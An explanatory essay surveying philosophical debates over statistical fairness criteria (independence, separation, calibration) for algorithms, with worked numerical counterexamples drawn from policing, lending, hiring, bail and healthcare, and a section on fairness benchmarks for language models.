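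Police searches show how the proof works. Suppose officers search black drivers more often than white drivers, but find illegal goods in a smaller share of the searches of black drivers. If black drivers were more likely to be carrying something, officers who used the same threshold of suspicion for everyone would search them more often, but those searches would succeed at least as often as searches of white drivers. If black drivers were less likely to be carrying something, the lower success rate would make sense, but officers using a single threshold wouldn't search them more often. Neither explanation fits both facts, so the officers must be searching black drivers on weaker suspicion.

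The judge in the table passes this combined test. She detains more of group A, but her detentions are right 60% of the time in both groups. If she detained everyone in group A, only 40% of those detentions would be right, and both tests would correctly indicate a lower threshold for group A.

The proof assumes that, as risk increases, a group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It can fail when one group's risks are more spread out than the other's. In Gaebler and Goel's illustration, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 38% of another group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. Both tests wrongly suggest that the second group faces a stricter standard.

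Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police searches, and found that it approximately held. They could only estimate the risks, because nobody knows, for example, whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies, they found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people.

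Two criteria that are unreliable separately can be strong evidence together. But the combined test detects discrimination only in the sense of different thresholds for different groups, and it is often inconclusive. For example, COMPAS rated black defendants medium or high risk more often than white defendants, but those ratings were also correct slightly more often, so the two criteria give conflicting results.

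### Algorithms and the institutions that use them

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a different objection, which would remain even if statisticians solved infra-marginality. A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, such as asking whether a ballot paper is democratic. The ballot's design matters to whether an election is democratic, but the question applies to the election as a whole. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they ask whether an algorithm is fair, because its statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. That depends on the officials who use the algorithm, the rules they follow and the chances people have to appeal.

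For example, Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that white defendants benefited more than black defendants when Kentucky introduced risk scores in its courts. The scores were not more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while black and white defendants in the same county saw similar gains.

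Suppose, for example, that release rates rise by 20 percentage points in a rural county with 900 white and 100 black defendants, and by 5 points in a city with 500 of each. The average rise is about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 for black defendants. An auditor who examined only the scores could not predict that difference.

In other cases, the worst problem isn't a difference between groups. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they might commit. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether it predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when glasses or a bookshelf appeared in the picture. A tool like that might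 treat every race equally and still demean everyone who has to perform for it. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, and a criterion applied to one tool at a time can't detect that pattern.

Dutch officials used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Narayanan thinks the root problem in such cases is that people can't challenge accusations based on faulty data. The disparity in Amazon's free same-day delivery was easy to find. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. The hard question was how far a company must go to make up for a history of segregation. Narayanan thinks voters and public debate, rather than a formula, should settle that question.

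He would prefer researchers to study whole institutions, including choices that comparisons between groups leave out, such as where to set the threshold for detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. If so, the judge in the table probably wrongs nearly everyone she detains, in both groups.

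Despite his title, Narayanan doesn't deny that the criteria are evidence. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook he co-wrote, treats equal error rates as a meaningful criterion, and he describes all such criteria as "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination in the wider system. This is close to Fleisher's view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person or group fares next to another, from complaints about what a person is owed regardless of how anyone else fares. This distinction helps answer the rest of his argument, because group criteria can be evidence only for comparative complaints. The missing right of appeal and the pointless video interview therefore show that a system can be unjust in ways the criteria don't cover, but not that a racial gap is weak evidence of racial unfairness. If the problem is how officials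 use a score, an auditor can apply the criteria to their decisions instead. Stevenson's findings about Kentucky came from comparing release decisions by race and county.

### What a group is

Every group criterion depends on data that sort people into groups. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object that researchers argue about what equality between groups requires but hardly ask what a group is. They are constructivists about race and sex. On their view, a woman's sex as a social status consists partly of the expectations, practices and patterns of treatment that go with being a woman in her society, so it is not just a fact about her body.

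A well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared when researchers compared men and women within each department, because women applied more often to competitive departments. In a simplified version, 80 men and 20 women apply to engineering, which admits 60% of its applicants, while 20 men and 80 women apply to English, which admits 20%. Each department treats the sexes equally, yet the university admits 52 men and 28 women.

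The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from sex directly to admission, and others run from sex to department and from department to admission. Pearl identifies intentional discrimination with the direct arrow, so an analyst should compare men and women who applied to the same department. This assumes that one could change the link between sex and choice of department without changing sex itself.

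Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They compare it to studying the effect of being Catholic while holding belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass fixed. These are part of what Catholicism is, so an analyst who holds them fixed is no longer studying the effect of being Catholic. They think the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex is in our society.

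They add an argument about why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it isn't like rejecting women. The two would be more alike if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. So the patterns an analyst holds fixed are the ones that make sex a category worth protecting.

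Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is mainly about causal diagrams, but it also affects group criteria, because separation and sufficiency hold something fixed too. Separation compares only people with the same recorded outcome. If heavy policing is part of what it is to be black in America, comparing only people with the same arrest record may leave out some of the treatment that the comparison was meant to examine. A system that never receives anyone's race may still act on race through other features. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on a feature correlated with race is a decision based on race, and looks to constructivism for the answer.

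Measured gaps between groups can depend on how people are assigned to those groups. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that researchers pay little attention to who assigns racial categories and how, although the categories have changed considerably since the late nineteenth century. If one court records the arresting officer's judgment of a defendant's race and another asks the defendant, the same tool could show different racial gaps in the two courts.

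All of this is compatible with group statistics being evidence. In the simplified admissions case, constructivists have more reason than Pearl to worry about the university's 24-point gap. For Pearl, learning which departments people applied to removes the evidence of discrimination, so it is an undercutting defeater. It may not be one for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because the choice of department is part of the pattern that concerns them. They claim only that we must say what the group is before we can tell what a gap is evidence of. They also accept that acting on sex isn't always wrong, and that we also need a moral theory to decide when it is.

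Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a stronger claim in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, that it is a mistake to detect discrimination by asking how someone would have fared if only their race had been different. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that researchers can change a signal of someone's race without changing their race. In one experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with names that sounded either black or white, and compared how many applicants got a call back. The names matter only because employers infer race from them, so Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among black Americans but which people in a survey didn't recognise as black names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*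 (2025) reports that many researchers regard experiments of this kind as the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

Weinberger accepts for the sake of argument that race is socially constructed, but denies that this makes it the same thing as its signals. The value people place on authentic paintings is also socially constructed. One can still test whether authenticity affects a painting's price by listing a genuine work as a forgery, which doesn't make it one, and seeing what buyers offer.

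Weinberger concedes that the method sometimes fails. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man speaking Hillary Clinton's lines and a woman speaking Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Clinton more than Clinton herself, partly because he smiled so much. But people react differently to a man's smile and a woman's, so a fair test might have had to change the smiling too, and then the gestures and the jokes, with no clear limit on what else to change. In such cases, Weinberger thinks it may no longer make sense to ask what gender alone caused. He still thinks the law needs this kind of question where it can be answered, because otherwise nobody could distinguish an employer who rejects applicants for their race from one who simply dislikes them.

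This defends experiments more directly than it defends group criteria, since an auditor can't change the name on a file if the algorithm never reads names. But if race is a social status that people in a society can usually recognise, a recorded label can track it well enough for a comparison to be informative, even if the status consists of much more than the label. Weinberger describes a study that relies on such labels, in which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial mix of drivers whom police stopped by day with the mix at night, when officers can't easily see who is driving. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race to decide whom to stop. The comparison would miss discrimination that doesn't depend on seeing the driver, such as sending more patrols to black neighbourhoods at all hours.

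## Whether a fair system can fail a criterion

Hedden's coin example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* suggests that a fair system can fail most group criteria. The system in the example still satisfies strong calibration and base rate tracking, so anyone who thinks that no group criterion is necessary for fairness needs other counterexamples for those two.

### Giving everyone the same score

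Fleisher imagines a city deciding which houses need their lead paint removed. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. Overlooking a contaminated house may poison a child, while treating a clean one costs comparatively little. The city's system therefore gives every house the top score of 10, and the city treats them all. Fleisher thinks nobody could reasonably complain of unfair treatment.

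This could be sensible under the formula for when to act from the discussion of juries. If overlooking a contaminated house is 50 times as bad as treating a clean one, the city should treat any house whose risk is above 1/51, or about 2%. If even the safest-looking houses exceed that, the city should treat them all and has no reason to sort them.

Suppose 40% of black homeowners and 20% of white homeowners have lead paint. Among homeowners with a score of 10, black homeowners then have lead paint twice as often as white homeowners, so the system fails even the weak form of calibration by group. It also fails base rate tracking, because the average score is the same for both groups while their base rates differ by 20 percentage points. But it meets independence and separation exactly, because the city treats every house, which makes the false positive rate 100% and the false negative rate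 zero in both groups. The case therefore counts only against treating calibration and base rate tracking as conditions for fairness.

A defender of calibration might answer that a 10 here is an instruction to treat the house, not an estimate of its risk. This is partly right. Suppose the work takes three years and the city uses the scores to decide where to start. Black families would then wait as long as white families, even though the Black families' houses are twice as likely to contain lead, and they could fairly object that the scores hid this. So the example works only if the score is used solely to trigger the same treatment for everyone. It refutes the claim that every fair scoring system is calibrated, but not the narrower claim that fair scores are calibrated when people rely on them as estimates of risk.

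Fleisher mentions a related case from Grant, aimed at base rate tracking. A lender's algorithm overstates the default risk of some black applicants, but only those whose risk is low enough that they still get loans. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a risk score below 20%. There are 100 black and 100 white applicants, and in each group 50 have a 2% risk of default and 50 have a 30% risk. The scores are accurate except that the low-risk black applicants get 6% instead of 2%. The average score is then 18% for black applicants and 16% for white ones, although both groups have a base rate of 16%. The scores fail base rate tracking and strong calibration, but the lending decisions meet independence and separation because the lender approves the low-risk half of each group.

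Grant's case is less convincing than the lead paint case, because it is easier to agree that the loans are fair than that the scores are. If the bank later used the scores to set interest rates, low-risk black borrowers would pay more for no good reason. Eva could say that these predictions are unfair in themselves, even while they do no harm. She would find that harder to say about the lead scores, which overstate everyone's risk, most of all for white homeowners.

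Eva gives his own example against calibration, and Fleisher uses it too. Applicants for car insurance are divided into four groups by age (young or old) and credit score (high or low). Suppose that 30% of drivers with low credit scores and 10% of those with high ones make a claim, whatever their age, and that half the drivers of each age have low credit scores. An insurer that ignores credit gives everyone a risk score of 20%. The score is accurate on average for young drivers and for old ones, so it is calibrated by age, but it is not calibrated across the four groups. Nobody seems to be treated unfairly because of their age.

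This counts against requiring calibration for every way of dividing people into groups, which Hu's argument about reference classes had already made implausible. It is a weak objection to requiring calibration only for groups such as races and sexes. A stronger objection would need the four groups to be ones like black women and white men, and then it would be much less obvious that a miscalibrated score was fair.

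### Mistakes that leave nobody worse off

The usual example against separation involves an offer people can refuse. In *Just Machines*, Castro imagines an official who wants to prevent violence by defendants out on bail and has a limited supply of vouchers for free anger-management counselling. Men are much more likely than women to commit violent offences while on bail. The official uses a calibrated but imperfect tool and gives vouchers to everyone it rates high-risk.

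Castro says that this tool would behave much like an imaginary detention tool described earlier in the same paper. With men and women in place of that tool's black and white defendants, its figures are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, would offend | 160 | 40 |
| Rated high, would not offend | 40 | 10 |
| Rated low, would offend | 20 | 20 |
| Rated low, would not offend | 80 | 80 |
| Share rated high | 67% | 33% |
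| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 11% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The tool meets sufficiency. It also meets base rate tracking if a high rating counts as a score of 0.8 and a low one as 0.2, since the average scores are then 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the base rates. It fails independence and separation. (Castro describes the gap in false positives as two to one, but the fractions given, 2/15 and 1/15, are shares of all defendants. Among those who would not offend, the gap is three to one.)

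If a high rating meant jail, harmless men could complain that they were three times as likely as harmless women to be locked up. But here a high rating means an offer of free counselling, which they can decline, so Castro concludes that using the tool is fair. Fleisher calls this kind of example "valence reversal", because the statistics stay the same while the result of a positive prediction changes from bad to good.

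Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that the difference between harms and benefits can matter so much. A court that gives someone a short sentence could be said to give them the benefit of avoiding a long one. And he thinks that if a job turned out to leave whoever got it worse off, fairness would still require the same of the hiring process. He is right that one can often redescribe a harm as a missing benefit. But the voucher case doesn't depend on the description, because a person wrongly jailed is worse off than if the tool had been right about them, while a man wrongly offered counselling is not.

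The more harmful mistake in the voucher case is the false negative, and the disparity in false negatives is the reverse of the disparity in false positives. Among people who would commit a violent offence, the tool misses a third of the women and a ninth of the men. If counselling would have kept one of those women out of prison, she has lost something important. The example is therefore a strong objection to equal false positive rates, the criterion Castro was attacking, but a weaker one to separation as a whole.

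One could reply that the vouchers exist to prevent violence, and that nobody has a claim to one. Moving a voucher from a man rated high to a woman rated low would give it to someone a quarter as likely to offend, which is a good reason for the policy. But whether the policy is fair to the women the tool missed depends on whether they had a claim to help. If they did, the policy is somewhat unfair to them, even if it is worth adopting.

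### Fair decisions that are not calibrated

Fleisher also reverses an example that seems to support calibration. Suppose a college scores applicants on how likely they are to graduate, and black applicants with a 7 graduate more often than white applicants with a 7 because the designers lowered black applicants' scores to keep them out. That is plainly unfair. Now suppose black applicants with a 7 graduate less often, say 60% of the time compared with 70%, because the designers raised their scores to promote diversity and redress past injustice. Calibration fails in both versions, but Fleisher considers the second fair. If the designers raise the scores so far that the scores overstate how often black students graduate, the system also fails base rate tracking. Whether it meets independence or separation depends on the applicants and the cut-off.

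Fleisher acknowledges that the example persuades only people who think affirmative action can be fair. Even they might ask why the scores had to change. The college could leave the scores accurate and admit black applicants with a 6 and white applicants with a 7. It would still be practising affirmative action, its scores would be calibrated, and its tutors would know which students were likely to need support.

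Miscalibrated scores can also favour a disadvantaged group in practice. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. The platform's model underestimated the risk that black borrowers would default and overestimated the risk for women. Loans to black borrowers and to men earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that those borrowers got relatively favourable terms. A supporter of affirmative action might welcome the error for black borrowers but would find it hard to defend the one for women. The platform could correct both errors by including race and gender in the model, which many people would consider unfair for a different reason.

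Lippert-Rasmussen has a better case against calibration, which doesn't involve favouring anyone. Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism kept women from getting the experience it requires, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly recognises 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
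|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified, and are | 162 | 18 |
| Judged qualified, but are not | 32 | 48 |
| Judged unqualified, but are qualified | 18 | 2 |
| Judged unqualified, and are | 288 | 432 |
| Share judged qualified | 39% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 27% |

The committee meets separation exactly but fails independence and sufficiency. It also fails base rate tracking, as Stewart and colleagues' impossibility theorem implies. Yet the committee would treat any application the same way if the name at the top changed from a man's to a woman's, so an experiment like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, with men's and women's names, would detect no bias.

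To make its judgments calibrated, the committee would have to trust a good application less when it came from a woman, because fewer of the other women are qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen supports the verdict by supposing that the committee gives men extra points for being men. If it now judges 95% of the qualified men and 20% of the unqualified men to be qualified, then 171 of the 235 men it judges qualified actually are, which is 73% and still far above the 27% for women. If a lack of calibration were enough to make the process unfairly biased against men, the committee would be unfairly biased against them even while giving them extra points.

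He also uses one of Long's own arguments to answer a different complaint. Long argued that harmless black defendants cannot complain about a higher false positive rate if the tool would have treated them the same had they been white. Similarly, an unqualified man whom the committee rejects might complain that its positive verdicts are wrong more often about women, but if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of being wrongly accepted would still have been 10%.

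Lippert-Rasmussen then asks why courts should be different from employers. He considers whether it matters that a machine makes the prediction, that the state makes the decision, or that the evidence is statistical and the defendant did not volunteer it. He thinks none of these explains why calibration would be necessary in one case and not the other. He accepts that this doesn't prove the two cases are alike, but places the burden of proof on people who think they differ. One possible difference is that a judge may use a score as an estimate of danger, while the committee's verdict settles whether someone is qualified. But an employer who interviews everyone judged qualified would also want to know that most of the women on the list are unqualified. The case shows that a process can be impartial between men and women and still give an employer less reliable information about one group than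 the other. Defenders of equalized odds can welcome this result, since they never thought calibration was necessary.

A fair system can also fail calibration because the records are biased. Castro imagines a tool called SEXTANT, which adjusts risk scores to allow for police who arrest black offenders more readily than white ones. Suppose that among the defendants it rates low-risk, 20% of each race reoffend, but the police catch all the black reoffenders and only half the white ones. The recorded rearrest rates will be 20% for black defendants and 10% for white defendants, so an auditor who relies on them will find that the tool is not calibrated. SEXTANT therefore fails calibration as auditors can measure it, but it is not a counterexample to calibration for actual reoffending, which it satisfies.

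### When the same answer is the wrong answer

A language model produces text instead of a risk score, so researchers often test it for bias by changing the group named in a question and checking whether the answer changes. Like independence, these tests require that results not vary with group membership. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of questions used to test language models for fairness and found that 32 treated differences between groups as something to avoid. They argue that this is often a mistake, because the correct answer to some questions depends on the group.

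They built eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In each set, the right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and alike in the other half. Four of the sets are factual. One question describes a clothing store that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which the store may refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four sets depend on values. One question asks whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

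Wang and colleagues score each model in two ways. "Difference awareness" is the share of first-half questions that the model answers correctly. "Contextual awareness" is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly picks out a group in the second half. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that answers every first-half question correctly but also picks out a group in every second-half question scores 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

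They tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests of fairness, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. The researchers also gave three of the larger models four prompts meant to reduce bias, and these lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, when told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

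The factual questions are good evidence that fairness doesn't require identical answers about every group. An employer who followed a model's advice to treat hijabs like baseball caps would discriminate against Muslim women. The questions about values are weaker evidence, because people disagree about the answers. One set concerns whether to make a greater effort to recruit particular groups into an occupation, which raises the dispute about affirmative action again. Wang and colleagues allow for this disagreement by letting users choose the sets whose values they accept. None of the questions bears on separation or sufficiency, since the tests compare answers about groups, not error rates among people with known outcomes.

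### Whether limiting a criterion to one setting saves it

Contextualists can accept many of these cases, since their view allows equal false positive rates to matter for jail but not for free counselling. Fleisher therefore proposes constructing counterexamples within a single setting. He starts with a case that contextualists themselves use, keeps the system's task the same, and changes other details until the system is fair but fails the criterion.

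He applies it to the programme that pays families to keep children in school, which Loi and colleagues used to derive separation from fair equality of chances. Here a positive is a pupil who needs help, meaning one who would leave school without the money. A false positive is a pupil who gets the money but would have stayed anyway. (Fleisher describes false positives as pupils who get the money and still drop out, but those pupils did need help, so on this definition they are true positives whom the money failed to keep in school.)

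Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 black pupils and 200 of 1,000 white pupils need the money. The table compares the original programme with one that deliberately favours black pupils and one that pays everybody:

| | Original | Favours black pupils | Pays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pupils who need it: share paid | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| White pupils who need it: share paid | 75% | 75% | 100% |
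| Black pupils who don't need it: share paid | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| White pupils who don't need it: share paid | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Black recipients who need it | 71% | 60% | 40% |
| White recipients who need it | 48% | 48% | 20% |

The second programme fails separation because it treats equally needy pupils differently. Giving more money to black pupils would not by itself make it fail, since the original programme pays 420 black pupils and 310 white ones and still meets separation. Fleisher thinks the second programme is entirely fair because its purpose is to promote diversity and redress historical wrongs.

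Fleisher also suggests paying everyone, as in the lead-paint case. This is not a counterexample to separation, because both groups have the same error rates. No needy pupil misses out, and every pupil who doesn't need the money gets it. The programme fails sufficiency and base rate tracking, but Loi and colleagues never claimed that either was necessary here.

He also suggests following Eva and looking for a disparity between subgroups. Suppose the programme pays 75% of needy pupils of each race, but 90% of needy pupils with good grades and 60% of those with bad grades. Loi and colleagues apply their principle only to socially salient groups, and pupils with bad grades are probably not such a group. If the neglected subgroup were black girls, the principle might apply, but then few people would be sure that the programme was fair. Assigning the money by lottery and imagining an unlucky draw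 would not help either, because a lottery always satisfies the principle.

So only the variant that favours black pupils counts against separation, and it depends on the same disputed judgment as the admissions score. A contextualist who shares that judgment can still reply that the setting has changed. Fleisher anticipates this reply and says that the new programme keeps everything Loi and colleagues use to define a setting, namely the advantage, what justifies giving it to some people and not others, and the relevant groups. He adds that drawing finer distinctions between settings to escape counterexamples would make contextualism look even more ad hoc.

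But the justification for the payments has probably changed. If the school is right to redress past wrongs, then a pupil's claim to the money depends on having suffered from those wrongs as well as on need. Two equally needy pupils may then have unequal claims, so the principle no longer requires separation among them. If only need counts, the programme is unfair to the needy white pupils who miss out, so it is not a counterexample. Either way, the case does not refute fair equality of chances. Someone who thinks that those white pupils have a real complaint, but that redress outweighs it, would be closer to the contributory view than to contextualism.

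The reply makes contextualism harder to use. If an auditor finds that the school pays 90% of needy black pupils and 75% of needy white ones, she can't conclude that the programme is unfair until she knows whether anything besides need justifies the payments. Until then, she can only treat the gap as a reason to ask what the school is trying to do, which is what Fleisher thinks she should do anyway. Contextualists also need a reason, independent of the gap, for saying that past wrongs strengthen a pupil's claim. Otherwise a school that favoured white pupils could defend itself by naming some other consideration that happened to fit its figures.

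## Whether meeting a criterion makes a system fair

Even if some fair systems fail a criterion, meeting it could still guarantee that a system is fair. Refuting this requires an example of an unfair system that meets the criterion.

To show that a system can meet a fairness criterion and still be unfair, we need more than an example of a useless system. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) points out that a classifier that gives everyone a positive label satisfies independence however many mistakes it makes. A clinic that told every visitor they had diabetes would satisfy both independence and separation, but no group could complain that the clinic treated it worse than another.

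### Careful selection for one group and a lottery for another

Fleisher imagines a college whose applicants are 80% white and 20% black. It predicts accurately which white applicants would graduate, but picks black applicants at random. Suppose there are 800 white and 200 black applicants, and half of each group would graduate. The table shows two lotteries the college might use:

| | White applicants | Black applicants, 45% lottery | Black applicants, 10% lottery |
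|---|---|---|---|
| Would graduate, admitted | 320 of 400 | 45 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Would not graduate, admitted | 40 of 400 | 45 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Share admitted | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 55% | 90% |

The college meets independence with the 45% lottery. (Fleisher describes the college as admitting the same number from each group, but independence requires the same rate.) A black applicant who would graduate has a 45% chance of getting in, compared with 80% for a white one. Half the black students it admits will drop out, and someone might later cite that as a reason to admit fewer black students.

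The 10% lottery is even worse for black applicants, since the college turns away 90% of those who would have graduated. But it satisfies equal false positive rates, because the college admits a tenth of the unsuitable applicants in each group.

Full separation rules out both lotteries. A lottery should pick the same share of people who would graduate as of people who wouldn't, so its expected true and false positive rates are equal. The college could match those rates for white applicants only by choosing them no better than chance. Fleisher suggests that the lottery might happen to pick the right black students. But even with only 20 black applicants, ten of whom would graduate, a random draw of nine would contain exactly eight future graduates about once in 370 tries. Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected rates to exclude flukes like this, so a counterexample to separation needs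 a different case.

### Hidden subgroups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gives a positive label only to black men and white women. It labels half of each race and half of each sex positive, so it looks even-handed to anyone who checks race and sex separately.

Their classifier pays no attention to merit, but a more selective one can have the same fault. Take an employer with 100 applicants from each of four groups, half of them qualified:

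| | Qualified men hired | Qualified women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| White | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The employer would not hire a black woman or a white man, yet it meets independence, separation and sufficiency for both race and sex. It hires a quarter of the applicants of each race, so it meets independence. Within each race, it hires half of the qualified applicants and none of the unqualified ones, so it meets separation. Everyone it hires is qualified, as are a third of those it rejects, and these rates are also the same for each race, so it meets sufficiency. The figures for men and women are the same. The employer can meet all three criteria at once because the base rates are equal.

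Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), they later showed that common fairness algorithms often satisfy a constraint for each attribute separately but substantially violate it for groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as black women.

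Checking the combinations too would help, but their number grows quickly. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, which is 262,144 for 18 attributes. They prove that finding a violation among so many groups is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Their method is a game in which one program trains a classifier and another looks for the group the classifier treats most unequally. Using 18 attributes from a data set on communities and crime, they roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of groups. They don't attempt this for every conceivable group, because the people a classifier wrongly labels positive would then count as a group, with a false positive rate of 100%.

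### Biases that cancel out

Checking more groups doesn't help when two biases cancel out. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* describes a jury that convicts black defendants more readily than white ones, and prosecutors who charge black people on weak evidence but white people only on strong evidence. Here is a version with numbers, in which the strength of the evidence determines how likely a defendant is to be guilty:

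| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong case (90% guilty) | 250, all convicted | 100, all convicted |
| Middling case (50% guilty) | 70, all acquitted | 70, all convicted |
| Weak case (10% guilty) | 100, all acquitted | 250, all acquitted |
| Innocent people convicted | 25 of 150 | 45 of 270 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 45 of 270 | 25 of 150 |

Both error rates are one in six for each race, so the trials satisfy separation. But in a middling case, the jury convicts the defendant if he is black and acquits him if he is white. The false positive rates match only because prosecutors bring so many hopeless cases against innocent black people. If the jury held everyone to the standard it uses for white defendants, it would convict 10 of the 270 innocent black defendants, or about 4%.

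Dividing the defendants by sex or age as well might not expose the double standard. Predictive values would give an auditor a clue, since 90% of the white defendants the jury convicts are guilty, compared with 74% of the black defendants it convicts.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

The weak form of calibration permits absurd scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 1 minus a person's true risk. People with the same score still have the same risk, but the people with the highest risk get the lowest scores.

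A more realistic counterexample, used by Eva and by Corbett-Davies and Goel, is based on redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to black applicants by refusing to lend in the neighbourhoods where they live. Suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white people apply to a bank that scores their risk of default by postcode alone. Eastside is home to 800 of the black applicants and 200 of the white ones, and 30% of each group there would default. The other applicants live in Westside, where 10% of each group would default. The bank refuses anyone with a score above 20%, so it refuses every applicant from Eastside.

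If half the Eastside applicants of each race have a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk, the bank could have told them apart by their incomes and credit histories. Instead, it turns away 400 black applicants and 100 white ones who are as safe as anybody in Westside. Its scores still match the default rates exactly for both races, so they meet even the strong form of calibration and therefore base rate tracking, which Eva doesn't claim is sufficient for fairness.

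Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this discrimination because the bank gives up profitable loans to avoid black customers. They add that an inexperienced developer could accidentally produce much the same scores by leaving out useful information. The developer would be less to blame than the bank, but the 400 applicants would lose just as much.

A score can also be calibrated for the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm was typical of tools that affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness.

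The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on treating them when they were ill. A black patient and a white patient who were each likely to cost $10,000 would get the same score, although the black patient was probably sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this bias would have raised the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

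The algorithm was not calibrated for illness, so this doesn't refute the claim that calibration for illness is sufficient for fairness. But an auditor who tested the algorithm against cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found little wrong.

Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, describe a kind of unfairness that more accurate outcomes wouldn't reveal. In their model of a job market, a firm offers a candidate low wages because it believes other firms would treat the candidate badly too. Nothing that happens in the market proves the belief wrong. The firm needn't dislike the candidate, who may be as skilled as anyone else. They show that enforcing independence or separation doesn't prevent this unfairness. They object to unequal relations of power and status rather than to an unequal distribution of jobs.

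### Matching people before comparing them

Most defenders of the criteria can accept these cases, because they claim only that a system must meet a criterion to be fair. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) makes the stronger claim that revised versions of separation and predictive parity are sufficient for avoiding unfair discrimination. The revision uses matching, a technique for estimating causal effects by comparing only people who are alike in relevant ways. Beigang's thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), presents this approach as a way to resolve the conflict between the two criteria.

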